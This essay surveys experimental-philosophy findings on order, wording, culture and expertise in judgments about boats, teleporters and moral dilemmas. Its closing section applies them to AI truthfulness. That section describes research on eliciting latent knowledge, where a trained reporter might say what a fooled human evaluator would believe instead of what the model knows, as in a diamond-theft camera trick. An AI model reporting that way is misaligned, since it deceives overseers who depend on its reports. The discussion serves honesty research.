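| Whether people washed their hands after a disgusting film scene | d = 0.85 | d = 0.01 |
| Whether people drank something bitter or sweet | d = 1.22 (57 people) | Negligible (1,137 people) |
| Whether people solved trick problems first, to make them reflect | p = 0.05 | d = 0.14, not significant (729 people) |

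The last three experiments were about moral judgments. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 51 studies, with 5,102 participants, that tested whether feeling disgusted about something irrelevant makes people judge more harshly. The average effect was d = 0.11. It fell to −0.01 after they corrected for publication bias, journals' tendency to favor studies that find an effect.

One order effect does replicate. In the sidetrack dilemma, someone can save five people from a runaway train by turning it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the person can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge. People are more likely to say that turning the train is wrong if they have just read about the footbridge. Reading about the sidetrack first has much less effect on what they say about the footbridge, and in many studies it has no effect.

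Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann explain this by what readers pay attention to. People considering the sidetrack normally think about the five who will live. Pushing the man is what saves the five, so nobody can think about that rescue without thinking about his death. Readers who then turn to the sidetrack notice the one victim there too. If this explanation is right, there should be no such effect for a dilemma in which pushing three people out of the train's way causes another person's death, and they found none.

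All these experiments concern knowledge or morality, so they are only indirect evidence about raccoons and boats. But they suggest that researchers should replicate an order effect in a large sample before worrying about it.

### Changing the words

Florian Cova and colleagues organised a project to replicate experimental philosophy studies. By Knobe's account, 90 percent of the studies that varied the text of the story or question replicated. By contrast, almost none of the studies that varied only the surroundings have replicated when researchers tried to repeat them. A high replication rate shows that an effect is real, but it doesn't show that the effect is large.

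Some changes in wording reverse the majority answer. In an experiment by Shaun Nichols and Knobe, participants read about a universe in which earlier events completely determine everything people do. Most said no when asked whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible for their actions, but most said yes when asked whether Bill, a man in that universe, was fully responsible for killing his wife and children.

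Knobe doesn't count this as evidence that people's judgments are unstable. He calls judgments unstable if people answer exactly the same question differently in different situations, and inconsistent if their answers to different questions can't all be true. He argues only that judgments are surprisingly stable, which gives little reassurance to a researcher who wants to know whether rewording a question about a teleporter will change the answers.

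Still, some additions to a question don't matter. The 2006 experiment with borderline items also tested whether people disagree because nobody has told them what the classification is for. One group of students classified things for practical purposes, such as a department store's stock database, another for technical purposes, such as tax rules, and a third for no stated purpose. The share of answers that went against the majority was 17 percent with a practical purpose, 18 percent with a technical one and 19 percent with none. Students in all three groups gave the same answer about 90 percent of the time when they repeated the task. Most people apparently classified things in their usual way whatever the purpose.

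### Thirty studies against a hundred

The dispute about culture began with Knobe's *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019), which cited 30 studies in which patterns first found in one group of people also appeared in others. Early experimental philosophers had reported striking differences between cultures and between men and women, and many philosophers assumed this was the field's main discovery. Knobe thinks the similarities are more surprising, especially for questions that people almost never discuss. He suggests that innate ways of thinking might explain them, though in 2021 he wrote that he had no idea why judgments are so stable.

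Vilius Dranseika and colleagues repeated Tobia's experiment about improvement and deterioration in six cultures. In five, people were reliably less willing to say that someone was still the same person when he had changed for the worse. The sixth sample, from the Netherlands, leaned the same way but not reliably, although a separate sample of Dutch lawyers did show the effect. Another team tested 14 philosophical stories and found a gender difference in only one. The other 13 included a story about whether "water" means the same thing on Earth and on Twin Earth, which divided men and women equally.

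Knobe also argues that disagreement can be stable. If people in every country split evenly between two answers, culture doesn't explain why they disagree. They might all feel drawn to both answers, which would fit his view that ambivalence underlies much apparent disagreement.

In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2021) accuse Knobe of cherry-picking. They list 100 studies that report differences between groups, including the experiment with the rowboat. Knobe cites only four of the papers on their list. They also point out that the well-known failures to replicate group differences concern studies from two papers. Those papers attacked the way philosophers work, so other researchers were keen to check them. As far as Stich and Machery know, nobody has published an attempt to replicate the cross-cultural and developmental studies that Knobe relies on.

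Neither list shows how common or how large the differences are. Stich and Machery asked colleagues for studies that had found differences, and stopped when they reached 100. They don't give effect sizes, because the original papers don't always report them. They also count personality, thinking style and academic discipline as demographic. Knobe had meant groups such as cultures, genders and ages, though he agrees that thinking style matters. Their total of over 40 million participants comes almost entirely from one online experiment about self-driving cars. Without Stich and Machery's three largest studies, the total is about 93,000.

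They also argue that some of Knobe's evidence of agreement shows another kind of difference. When people in many countries agree with one another but not with professional philosophers, the philosophers are the unusual group. Knobe concedes this in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*.

### How one study can support both sides

A difference is statistically significant if it is larger than chance would usually produce. That depends on the number of participants as well as on the size of the difference. Suppose that 70 percent of people in one country and 64 percent in another say that a repaired boat is the original. For two percentages p₁ and p₂ from samples of n₁ and n₂ people, a standard test calculates

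z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

and counts the difference as significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With 100 people from each country, z is about 0.9, so the difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 from each, z is about 2.9, so the difference is significant. Stich and Machery could add the larger study to their list, and Knobe could point out that clear majorities in both countries gave the same answer.

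Cova and colleagues asked over 2,000 people in 19 countries to imagine that someone disagreed with them about whether a thing was beautiful. The share who said that one of the two people must be right differed significantly between regions, but this was the least popular answer in every region.

Both sides also cite a study of free will with 5,268 participants. It compared judgments about a fully determined universe with judgments about a person who acts on his own decision but couldn't have done otherwise. The difference between the two was smaller among Asian participants than elsewhere. But when Knobe looked only at the determined universe, participants were about evenly split, with no significant difference between regions.

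A change of majority is also a poor measure of cultural difference, because a small shift is enough to cause one when opinion is evenly divided. Experiments on names show this. In one story, John has heard only that Gödel proved a famous theorem, but in fact Gödel stole it from a man called Schmidt. Participants decide whether John, when he says "Gödel", is talking about the thief or the man who proved the theorem. As with the catoblepas, the answer depends on whether a description determines what a word refers to. In 2004, Machery, Stich and colleagues found that a strong majority of their Asian participants went by the description, while Western participants were split. Later studies found a smaller difference. Across all the stories of this type that Knobe analysed, 56 percent of Western answers and 45 percent of Asian ones favoured the thief or his equivalent.

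Culture explains very little of this disagreement, because people from different cultures are only slightly more likely to disagree than people from the same one. Two of these Western answers picked at random would differ 49 percent of the time (2 × 0.56 × 0.44), while a Western and an Asian answer would differ 51 percent of the time (0.56 × 0.55 + 0.44 × 0.45). Culture can explain much more in other cases. By the same calculation, two Italians would disagree about the rowboat 30 percent of the time, and an Italian and a Nasa participant 63 percent of the time, if those small samples are representative.

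### Distortion or a different question?

When a change in presentation leads to a different answer, people may have made a mistake or may have answered a different question. One way to tell is to write out both answers in full, including what the classification is for and which sense of a word the speaker has in mind. If both can be true, people answered different questions. If they contradict each other and the case is the same, something has distorted at least one of them. This test also requires some evidence that people had the different purposes or senses in mind, since otherwise one could explain away any contradiction by inventing a second meaning.

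By this test, the order effect with the train is a distortion. The same train threatens the same people whichever dilemma comes first, so diverting it can't be wrong only for readers who have just read about a footbridge. But the test doesn't show which readers are mistaken. Reading about the footbridge first may make people treat two different cases as alike, or it may draw their attention to a death they should have considered anyway. Asking readers to imagine being the copy in a duplication story raises the same problem, because it also changes what they attend to without changing the facts.

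Stating a purpose usually made little difference in the 2006 experiment, but students who were classifying things for a department store's database were less likely to count refrigerators, dishwashers and telephones as furniture than typicality ratings would predict. A refrigerator can be part of a kitchen's furniture even if the store doesn't stock it under furniture. The students seem to have been thinking about the store, because the change mainly affected things that stores sell in other departments. They were also slightly more consistent, repeating 93 percent of their answers about furniture, compared with 89 percent when they had no purpose in mind. If the purpose had merely confused them, they should have become less consistent.

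People in different cultures may also understand the same words as different questions. Americans tend to say that a boss who knowingly causes a side effect, without caring about it, did so intentionally if it is harmful but not if it is helpful. Erin Robbins and colleagues found the opposite in some Pacific societies, where the story was about a High Chief instead of a company boss. They suspected that people there deferred to chiefs and so gave them credit for good results. When they replaced the chief with a commoner for other participants in Samoa and Vanuatu, people were much less likely to say that he had helped intentionally. The researchers concluded that the original difference came from what people believed about chiefs, not from a different concept of acting intentionally.

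## Do experts and reflective people answer differently?

When a survey shows that irrelevant details affect people's answers, a philosopher can reply in two ways. According to the expertise defence, trained philosophers are better at judging imaginary cases, so their judgments are better evidence than survey answers. According to the reflection defence, only judgments that people reach after careful thought matter, and surveys mostly collect first reactions.

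Tobia and two co-authors explain that the expertise defence requires philosophers' intuitions to differ from other people's and to be less influenced by irrelevant factors. Agreement among philosophers isn't enough, because they may all have learned the same answer from the same textbooks. The reflection defence similarly requires careful thought to change people's answers and make those answers less sensitive to irrelevant factors.

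### Philosophers and moral dilemmas

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, and varied the order. Order affected the judgments of all three groups about equally. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that these included the doctrine of the double effect, which says that it can be permissible to cause a death as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause it as a means. A philosopher who wants her principles to fit her verdicts may therefore end up with a theory that depends partly on the order in which she considered the cases.

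*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a later experiment that added a story about a disease, with the same outcomes described by either how many people would live or how many would die. Both order and framing affected philosophers as much as other academics. The effects were no smaller when participants had to wait before answering and think about other versions of the story. Philosophers who already knew such cases, had a stable opinion about them or called themselves experts on them were no less affected.

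Personality may influence experts too. Extraverted people are more likely to think that free will is compatible with determinism, and *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) reports that this influence persists among people with proven expertise in the free will debate.

Horvath and Wiegmann tested five well-known biases in expert ethicists and laypeople in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Daily Nous, 2021). Their results were more favourable to the expertise defence. The ethicists were less biased than the laypeople in two cases, including one where the wording switched between saving people and killing them. In the other three, the groups did not reliably differ.

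Schwitzgebel asked in a comment whether the two differences would survive a correction for running several tests. If the groups were equally biased and the five tests were independent, at least one test would show a significant difference about 23 percent of the time, and two or more would do so about 2 percent of the time. Chance could therefore easily explain one of the differences, but less easily both. Horvath and Wiegmann think more data might show that philosophers resist particular biases in particular circumstances, but they doubt this would satisfy people who hoped for a general defence of philosophers' intuitions.

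These experiments are only indirect evidence about boats and teleporters. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which asked professional philosophers roughly 100 questions, allows a more direct comparison. Among philosophers who would not push the man off the footbridge, 32.9 percent also refused to divert the train if they read about the footbridge first, compared with 16.5 percent if they read about it second. But it made no reliable difference whether philosophers chose a theory of personal identity before or after answering a question about a teleporter. The order effect with the train may be unusual even among philosophers.

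### Does a philosopher survive the teleporter?

PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports whether philosophers think using a teleporter that rebuilds people from new matter means survival or death. Of the 1,575 philosophers who answered, 39.7 percent chose only death, 34.8 percent only survival, and 25.5 percent gave another answer.

The last group covers respondents who were undecided, found the question too unclear, thought there was no fact of the matter, accepted both answers or wrote their own. One philosopher wrote in PhilPeople's *My Survey Responses* that teleportation is not possible. The published 2020 totals combine all these answers, but more detailed figures exist for a 2009 survey. Of all 3,226 people who took that survey, including students and others outside its main target group, 6.6 percent were undecided about the teleporter and 14.1 percent didn't know enough about the issue,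 according to Econlib (2009).

The question was the same in both years, but the 2020 survey covered many more departments. PhilPeople therefore compares similar departments in both years and, separately, the answers of people from the 2009 target group who responded both times. The table uses this method, and its last column also includes people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue.

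| Who answered | Year | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable departments | 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Comparable departments | 2020 | 36.0% | 34.3% | 29.7% |
| The same people | 2009 | 39.5% | 32.9% | 27.6% |
| The same people | 2020 | 35.9% | 33.8% | 30.3% |

PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* shows that the figures in the top row come from 931 philosophers, while the 2020 figures for comparable departments come from 648. With samples of this size, the rise in answers of "death" could easily be due to chance. Survival still had a slight lead in these mostly highly ranked departments, but death led in the larger survey, so the most popular answer depends partly on which philosophers one asks.

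Philosophers are at least as divided about teleportation as the laypeople in Weaver and Turri's experiment, most of whom thought that Derek had travelled to Venus. But participants had to say who in the story hugged Derek's wife, so they never had to consider whether he had died on the way.

Philosophers' theories of personal identity don't settle their verdicts on teleportation either. In 2020, about 705 respondents accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, but only about 555 accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives teleportation. So at least 150 people who favoured the psychological view didn't say that the person survives, even though the replica has all of the original's memories and character. Some may think that a person's psychology must continue through the same brain. Others may have skipped the question or been unsure.

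Even specialists disagree about personal identity. Among metaphysicians who chose a theory, 52 percent favoured the psychological view, compared with 62 percent of other philosophers. Philosophers agreed more about whether a person would survive having their brain replaced by a digital emulation. Of the 1,016 who answered, 54 percent said this would be death and 27 percent said survival.

### Thinking for another minute

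In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tested the reflection defence with four stories. They chose cases on which philosophers largely agree but laypeople don't, to see whether reflection made laypeople answer more like philosophers. In one story, Wanda reads the time from a station clock that has been broken for days but happens to be right. Most philosophers say she doesn't know the time, while laypeople are divided.

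In the first experiment, 179 people read about Wanda. The researchers encouraged some of them to reflect, in one of four ways:

- They had to wait 40 seconds before answering and think about variations of the story.
- They expected double pay if they gave the "right" answer.
- They knew that they would have to explain their answer in detail.
- They solved a mathematical puzzle first.

None of these made a reliable difference. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a moderate effect but could easily have missed a small one.

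Promising extra pay and asking for reasons had seemed to make people agree slightly more with philosophers, so Kneer and colleagues tested both again with 264 people. This time, people who expected extra pay were reliably more likely to say that Wanda knew the time, which philosophers deny. Asking for reasons had no reliable effect. The bonus may have led people to guess what the researchers wanted to hear, as money did in the experiment that paid people for matching another participant's reading of a rule.

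A third experiment used a story about Kate, who has studied for a history exam but forgets when Queen Elizabeth died. She writes down the correct year without much conviction. Participants were more willing to say that Kate knew the year than that she believed it, although most philosophers think that knowing something requires believing it. None of the four methods reliably changed participants' answers. The other two stories were the one about Gödel and one about a film company whose boss doesn't care whether a new policy makes its films better or worse. Kneer and colleagues report that all their attempts to find an effect of reflection failed.

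They also compared people who answered slowly with people who answered quickly, and people who enjoy analytical thinking with people who prefer to follow their intuitions. Again they found little sign that more reflective people agreed more with philosophers. Earlier studies had asked whether reflective people are less swayed by things like the order of the stories or the font. This is a better test of the defence, because people can become less biased without coming to agree with philosophers. People who enjoyed thinking or did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test were no less sensitive to these things.

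Being more reflective may not make people less prone to order effects. *One Way To Do Philosophy* describes a sample of 4,000 people in which those with philosophical training did up to three times better on tests of reflection than those without it. Yet professional philosophers showed order effects as large as other people's.

An odd pattern of answers may survive reflection because it isn't a mistake. In stories like the one about the film company, people are more willing to say that the boss knew about a bad side effect than about a good one. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side-effect effect* (2026) challenges the view that this difference is an error. To reduce errors, the researchers showed people both versions of a story at once in one experiment and explained the effect to them in another.

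### Does scientific training weaken belief in essences?

Biology students might believe less strongly in essences after learning that biologists have found no essence of tigers. But they also learn about DNA and common descent, which give them reasons to ignore an animal's appearance when classifying it. A biologist could therefore reject essences and still be more likely than other people to say that a disguised raccoon is a raccoon. Researchers would need to test people's beliefs about essences separately from how they classify animals.

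Evidence from other subjects gives little reason to think that education makes people classify things by appearance. Machery and colleagues linked more education to more essentialist answers, and Asplin linked biological reasons to essentialist answers. However, people with more education may also differ in other ways, and people may give biological reasons to defend answers they had already chosen.

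Training may also add a scientific standard without replacing the everyday one, as the Italian chemists' answers about mineral water suggest. We can learn little about the effect of training from the graduate students who judged modified salmon, because few of them had studied biology.

None of these studies compared trained biologists with other people on a mutation story. Researchers could give Hampton's hummingbird story to biology students at the start and end of their degrees, and to students of other subjects for comparison, using one version that mentions the animal's offspring and one that doesn't. If training makes people rely more on descent, mentioning the offspring should affect the biology students' answers more at the end of their degrees than at the start. Researchers could also ask the students whether all hummingbirds share a hidden property that makes them hummingbirds,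 to see whether that belief weakens even if their classifications don't change.

### Agreement, division or no choice

Reflection could bring people closer to agreement, divide them into more confident camps, or make them refuse to choose. The effect may depend on the case.

Professional philosophers largely agree about Wanda and about Gödel. Long reflection could have led them to agree, but people who already share the standard judgments may also be more likely to become philosophers, or philosophers may adopt those judgments from their teachers. Brief reflection didn't move laypeople towards the same answers, so reflection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

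People who did better on the reflection test were more evenly split about the rowboat, so there is no sign that reflection brings agreement about that case. But a more even split doesn't necessarily mean a sharper division, because that would require people on each side to become surer of their answers.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone survives the teleporter, and some are reluctant to choose an answer. Among everyone who picked survival or death in 2009, 57 percent only leaned towards their answer, so reflection doesn't seem to have produced two confident camps. However, these people hadn't all reflected for the same length of time, and nobody recorded their first reactions, so reflection may not have made them tentative.

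Defenders of reflection can also object that waiting 40 or 60 seconds isn't enough. The philosopher Kauppinen, whom Kneer and colleagues discuss, thinks that finding out someone's considered judgment requires a conversation in which a philosopher varies the examples, draws out their implications and offers other interpretations. Kneer and colleagues reply that the more demanding the definition of reflection, the less likely philosophers' own judgments are to meet it. They also object to definitions under which no survey could measure reflective judgments.

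Keil's interviews with children resembled the conversation Kauppinen has in mind, but as Asplin pointed out, they may have led the children to the expected answer instead of making them think harder. Longer discussions give an interviewer more opportunities to influence people's answers.

The people who took both PhilPapers surveys had eleven years to reconsider the teleporter, much longer than anyone in these experiments. As a group, they became slightly more evenly divided between survival and death, and slightly less likely to choose either. But the totals don't show how many individuals changed their minds, since switches in opposite directions would cancel out.

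Few studies have tested the effects of long deliberation or discussion. Researchers could ask people about the rowboat, randomly assign some of them to an hour's discussion with a neutral chair, and ask everyone again a week later. If they included "both" and "neither" as possible answers and asked people to rate their confidence, they could tell whether the discussion had led people to agree, made them surer of opposing answers, or made them less willing to choose.

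## Does "what a human would say" give an AI system one answer?

In the experiments with boats and teleporters, people who knew the same facts still gave different answers. This is a problem for developers who want an AI system to answer questions truthfully, because a natural standard for a correct answer is what a human would say, perhaps after learning all the facts.

### Reporting what a model has worked out

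The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train an AI system to report what it knows, including things that people can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what a camera would show after each possible plan, and the system chooses plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Under some plans, a thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the model must represent this trick internally, but people who watch the video won't notice it.

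Developers could add a second part, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. But two different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator converts the model's own description of the vault into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would say after watching the video. The two reporters disagree only when the video would fool a person, which is when the answer matters most.

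"What a human would say" is therefore the wrong standard if the human has only seen the video. A better standard is what she would say if she understood what had happened, but this requires translating the model's description into hers. The translation can be easy, for example if she thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad, and the model records what is at each point in space. A program can then search the points for the diamond. Translation is much harder if the model uses concepts that people don't recognise. Christiano and colleagues call matching the two descriptions "ontology identification".

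Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that rewarding correct answers can't guarantee an honest system. Even if all the feedback in training is correct, the system may learn to say what its evaluator would believe, provided the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training. The theorem doesn't show how likely this is, and it doesn't cover training methods that also use the system's internal workings.

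Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one to which the system assigns the highest probability. This definition requires the system to have a variable for whatever the question is about. They assume that the system shares all its variables with its developers and that every question clearly refers to one of them. They admit that without these assumptions the problem may be hard even to define. A system might record the position of every plank in John's shed for thirty years and have no variable for which boat is Drifter. If it then gave no answer, it wouldn't be concealing anything.

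### How the 2021 report treats unclear cases

Christiano and colleagues deliberately set such questions aside. They look for a "narrow" solution, which covers only questions whose answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. They suggest a training rule that penalises an answer only if it is unambiguously worse than an alternative, so a system could call either boat Drifter without penalty. But the people who judge the answers may not notice the ambiguity. Participants in the rowboat experiment were about equally certain whichever boat they chose, so each might have penalised the other answer.

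The report by Christiano and colleagues includes an example labelled "the ship of Theseus", about a chair. Even if a system describes the world as constantly changing fields, it should say that the chair you are sitting on is the one you sat on a minute ago. If someone has secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike, or replaced it one tiny piece at a time, the system would be wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Christiano and colleagues care much less about whether the rebuilt chair is the same one than about why it looks the same. They take a similar view of a strawberry that an AI system has made from scratch. The system needn't decide whether it is really a strawberry, but it should not tell people that it came from a strawberry plant.

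Another of their examples resembles Putnam's story about water. Suppose people think miasma, a kind of bad air, causes flu, while an AI system attributes flu to viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the system to say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people explain by miasma. They wouldn't want it to say so if someone had poisoned the guests. But a doctor today would say miasma doesn't exist. As with the catoblepas, the answer depends on whether the word refers to whatever people were dealing with or to what they believed it was.

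They think narrow answers may be enough for safety. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, and a system that keeps people safe gives them time to become wiser and settle the hard questions themselves. This is reasonable for thefts and most other dangers, but less so for changes people might choose. Someone may ask whether she would survive having her brain replaced by a digital emulation, and philosophers disagree about the answer even though nothing has gone wrong.

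Later work has not closed this gap. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that sufficiently varied examples can remove the ambiguity in people's feedback, but only if the system's concepts can be translated into theirs. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers whether a system could use a limited set of answers to objective questions to learn a concept that depends on people's values, and asks where the information about those values would come from. A similar problem arises with boats, because any number of examples of ordinary boats would fit both Andy's and Suzy's views of Drifter.

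### Five missing settings

People who know the facts will almost all agree on the answers to most everyday questions, such as whether the diamond is in the vault or whether John replaced the planks, however the questions are phrased. In unusual cases, "what a human would say" is incomplete until someone specifies which people are asked, how the question is worded, which answers they can choose from, what the purpose is and how much they reflect before answering.

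The table shows what happens in the boat case when these settings are changed one by one, using figures from Rose and colleagues and Dranseika. The percentages show how many people chose the repaired boat over the reassembled one.

| Setting | One version | Another version | Does the most common answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | All 22 countries: 64% | Nasa people in Colombia: 29% | Yes, to the reassembled boat |
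| Words | Story about friends borrowing a rowboat: 67% | Short story about a ship from 1900: 32% | Yes, to the reassembled ship |
| Options | Only the two boats: 66% | "Both" and "neither" as well | Yes, to "both" |
| Purpose | An outing: 66% | A museum exhibition: 50% | It becomes a tie |
| Reflection | No trick problems solved: 76% | All three solved: 58% | No |

The comparisons are rough because the two stories differ in more than wording and the last row compares different people. An AI developer who wanted to train a system on the human answer would still have to choose a row and a column, and in three of the five rows the choice of column would reverse the result.

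### Four ways to complete the phrase

One solution is to use the majority's answer. Developers can check it with a survey, and for ordinary words, such as "bird" for a robin, it tells them how most listeners will understand a sentence. But the majority depends on whom the developers ask and which answers they allow. If a system simply called the repaired boat Drifter, users also wouldn't learn that over a third of people had disagreed. And most people who had seen only the vault's video would be wrong about the diamond, so developers would have to tell them the facts before asking.

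Another approach is to ask what people would say after ideal reflection, with full information and unlimited time. This would remove mistakes that people would want to correct. Christiano and colleagues propose something similar for judging how good a distant future would be. A person chooses someone she would trust to judge, such as herself tomorrow. That person chooses someone in turn, and after many steps the last person chosen decides. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model with evaluators of varying reliability so that developers can later use what the model has learned about an "ideal" evaluator.

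The main objection is that ideal reflection may not produce a single answer. Professional philosophers have thought about teleporters for decades and still disagree. Developers also can't safely use language models to find out where reflection would lead. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of models re-enacted people's discussions of a logic puzzle and agreed with one another more often than the people had. On a new puzzle with the same structure, most of the groups that agreed almost completely agreed on a wrong answer. The researchers could detect this because the puzzle has a correct solution. In the rowboat case, nobody could tell whether the models had found the answer that people would reach or had just agreed too easily.

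A system could also give the answer that suits the asker's purpose. People often use words this way, which explains why a museum and a rowing party might want different boats. If the purpose isn't clear, the system can ask. Arbital's *Inductive ambiguity* describes how someone learning a category from pictures may notice that several categories fit the pictures, and ask which one the teacher meant. But a system that follows the asker's purpose may tell people what they want to hear. If John wants to sell the reassembled boat as the original, his purpose gives the system a reason to call it Drifter, but the buyer shouldn't accept that reason. When two people with opposing purposes rely on the same answer, the system has to decide whose purpose to serve.

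Finally, a system could describe the facts without giving a verdict. It could say that John replaced every plank over thirty years, then built a second boat from the old ones. Andy and Suzy can both accept this description, and it contains everything they need to apply their own standards. It also fits Christiano and colleagues' interest in why a thing looks the same. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) presents a tool that takes a related approach to philosophical questions by showing people the assumptions behind rival positions. Participants in a study of the tool had also used ChatGPT. They said it mostly returned their own ideas, and they couldn't tell how it had reached its answers or what it had left out.

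However, some people need a verdict. If John insured "Drifter" and one of the boats burns, the insurer must pay or refuse. A description can also mislead by what it omits, and even everyday terms like "replaced" and "old planks" have unclear cases. When people who know the facts disagree, it is probably best to state the facts first and then give a verdict for a stated purpose, such as deciding what the insurance policy was meant to cover. For most questions, such as whether there is milk in the fridge, this would waste time.

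### Do language models reproduce the disagreement?

Few researchers have tested language models on stories about disguised animals, rebuilt boats or copied people. The closest evidence comes from other philosophical stories and from general surveys.

*Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* tested language models on stories about free will in a fully determined universe. The models understood the stories better than human participants did, but their answers were highly sensitive to framing and question order. A model's answer therefore also depends on details that "what a human would say" leaves unspecified.

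*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models don't react as people do to small rewordings that change a story's meaning, and that different models can give substantially different answers. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) gave models a survey experiment on how accurate people think information is. The models reproduced the direction of several human effects but did not consistently match their size. When opinion is fairly evenly divided, as it is on the rowboat question, getting the size wrong can be enough to get the majority wrong.

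The most relevant test of whether models reproduce the spread of people's answers is Shi and Haupt's *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (2026). They gave seven models the profiles of 277 professional philosophers, including their specialities and where they had studied, and asked how each philosopher would answer the PhilPapers questions. On a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), the real philosophers' answers to a question had an average variance of 0.062, compared with 0.026 to 0.043 for the models' answers. One model gave practically the same answer for every philosopher on whether a statue and the lump of clay it consists of are one thing or two.

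This doesn't necessarily mean that the models underestimated how much philosophers disagree. Suppose that 53 percent of philosophers think the teleporter kills you, and that nothing in their profiles shows which ones think so. The best guess for each philosopher is "death", so a model that guessed as well as possible would give that answer 277 times. Shi and Haupt also set the temperature so that a model gives its most probable answer every time. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) found that this setting is one cause of the reduced variance in simulated answers. A fairer test would ask a model what percentage of philosophers choose each answer.

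The models' stereotypes are harder to excuse. In four of the seven models, simulated philosophers of biology were on average about 43 percentage points more likely than other simulated philosophers to accept a biological view of personal identity. The full PhilPapers survey shows no significant difference between these groups. The word "biology" seems to have skewed the models' answers. Stronger models released since then may do better.

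In general surveys, the loss of variety can be greater. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated answers with those in the World Values Survey, which covers attitudes in many countries. On average, the simulated answers had only about 24 percent of the standard deviation of the real ones. On homosexuality in Singapore, the figure was about 70 percent, apparently because the models represented it as a subject on which Singaporeans disagree. A model may therefore reproduce a well-known dispute, such as the one about the Ship of Theseus, better than a disagreement that few people have written about.

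Models may also judge unusual cases differently from people. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), models proposed counterexamples to definitions, as philosophers do when they test what a word means. Five people judged 60 of these and accepted 32 percent on average, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60 percent. But the people didn't agree much with one another either, with pairs scoring between 0.10 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. A developer who wanted to correct the model's judgments would first have to decide which of the five people to follow.
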